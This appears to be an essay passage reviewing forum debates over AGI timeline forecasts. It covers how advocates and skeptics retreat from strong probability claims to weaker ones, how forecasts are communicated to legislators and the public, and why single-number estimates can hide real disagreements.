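Another commenter thought this overlooked a second group of supporters. People at Oxford had argued for betting on unlikely but important outcomes well before the idea of imminent AGI became popular. They could support AI safety work without trusting any short timeline, so a mistake in the timelines would undermine the first group's reasons but mostly not theirs.

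A large gap is a reason to test both people's methods on questions that will have answers soon. It doesn't prove that either person reasons badly about everything, since someone can misunderstand AI and still be a good judge of vaccines or elections.

### Shifting between a strong claim and a weak one

Supporters of a high forecast sometimes respond to a challenge by saying that a much lower probability would be enough to justify the same work. A commenter on Baumann's 2018 post guessed that people who saw a 10 percent chance of AGI within ten years would say that a 1 or 2 percent chance also justified their work, because so much was at stake.

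Even a small chance of AGI may justify action, but this argument can mislead. Suppose a speaker tells a legislature that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and asks for two laws. One requires companies to report AI accidents, and is justified if the chance is above 0.5 percent. The other halts the development of advanced AI, and is justified only if the chance is above 20 percent. When a legislator questions the forecast, the speaker answers that even 1 percent would justify action. A 1 percent chance would justify the reporting law but not the halt.

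If the speaker returns to 50 percent in front of a friendlier audience, the legislators may conclude that the number was only a way to get attention. They may then stop listening to the sound case for accident reports. The speaker could have avoided this by stating the forecast at the start, along with the much lower probability that would be enough to justify each law.

Skeptics can make the same move in the other direction. They might say that AGI has essentially no chance of arriving within ten years, then defend only the weaker claim that it will probably take longer, which is compatible with a 40 percent chance. Byrnes made a similar objection to Bouchard's historical examples.

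Another commenter on Baumann's post worried that if people who work on AI safety loudly warn of AGI within ten years and it is nowhere near by then, the public will remember them as alarmists. The commenter suggested talking about the next 20 or 30 years instead. The reply was that how a forecast looks to the public is a separate question from what people should believe.

In a different forum discussion, one person argued that people might as well say "AGI is near", because the public will drop the "probably" from "AGI is probably near" anyway. A critic answered that some listeners do notice the difference, that these listeners are the most important people to persuade, and that unjustified certainty puts them off. When a speaker rounds 50 percent up to "soon", the audience also can't tell that speaker apart from someone who is 99 percent sure.

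### The case against comparing numbers

Some people who publish forecasts doubt that the numbers are very useful. One AI safety researcher gave AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance within the next 10 to 15 years but was uncomfortable doing so, because a single probability combines things the researcher had thought about carefully with things they knew almost nothing about. For example, the date of AGI depends on how many people will be doing original research in 15 years, and the researcher had no idea.

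The researcher also worried that people would copy one another's numbers and form camps around them. Once "short timelines" and "long timelines" become group names, a person who changes their estimate may seem to be changing sides, which makes it harder to respond to evidence.

Even an accurate estimate can lead to bad decisions if everyone uses it in the same way. Suppose ten funders all correctly believe that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and each supports only the project that looks best given that estimate. They may all choose projects that would produce results quickly. Research that would take 30 years then gets no funding, although all ten funders think there is an even chance that AGI is more than ten years away.

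Bouchard has an even lower opinion of such numbers. When asked in the same thread whether a forecast of well under 0.05 percent was a subjective guess, Bouchard said yes, and added that such guesses have very little meaning or value and may be worse than no guess.

A professional forecaster defended careful guesses. To estimate when AI will match human programmers, a forecaster might extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR. They might then move the date 15 months later because AI tends to do worse on real work than on benchmarks. The adjustment makes the forecast more subjective, but probably also more accurate.

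Bouchard answered that success on benchmarks might never carry over to real work, in which case no adjustment would help. Getting better at Go, for example, will never enable AlphaGo to bake. This is a good reason to doubt a date that comes from a trend line. But the skills might carry over, and a forecaster has to estimate how likely that is. If all such estimates are worthless, that includes the very low ones.

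Two people can give AGI the same probability and still disagree widely about how it could happen. Suppose Maria and Tom both put the chance of AGI within ten years at 20 percent. Maria thinks it can come only from language models, while Tom thinks language models are a dead end and expects a new approach. If language models stop improving for good, Maria's estimate should fall almost to zero and Tom's should stay at 20 percent. Until then, their disagreement would show up in a short conversation about their reasons but not in their estimates.

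Words, by contrast, can hide large disagreements, since two people can both call AGI "possible but unlikely" without noticing that one's odds are many times the other's. Maria and Tom would do better to publish the separate parts of their forecasts, including the chance that current methods can lead to AGI and the chance that something else will if they can't. Readers could then see where the two disagree, and anyone inclined to adopt the 20 percent figure would first have to decide whose reasons they accept.
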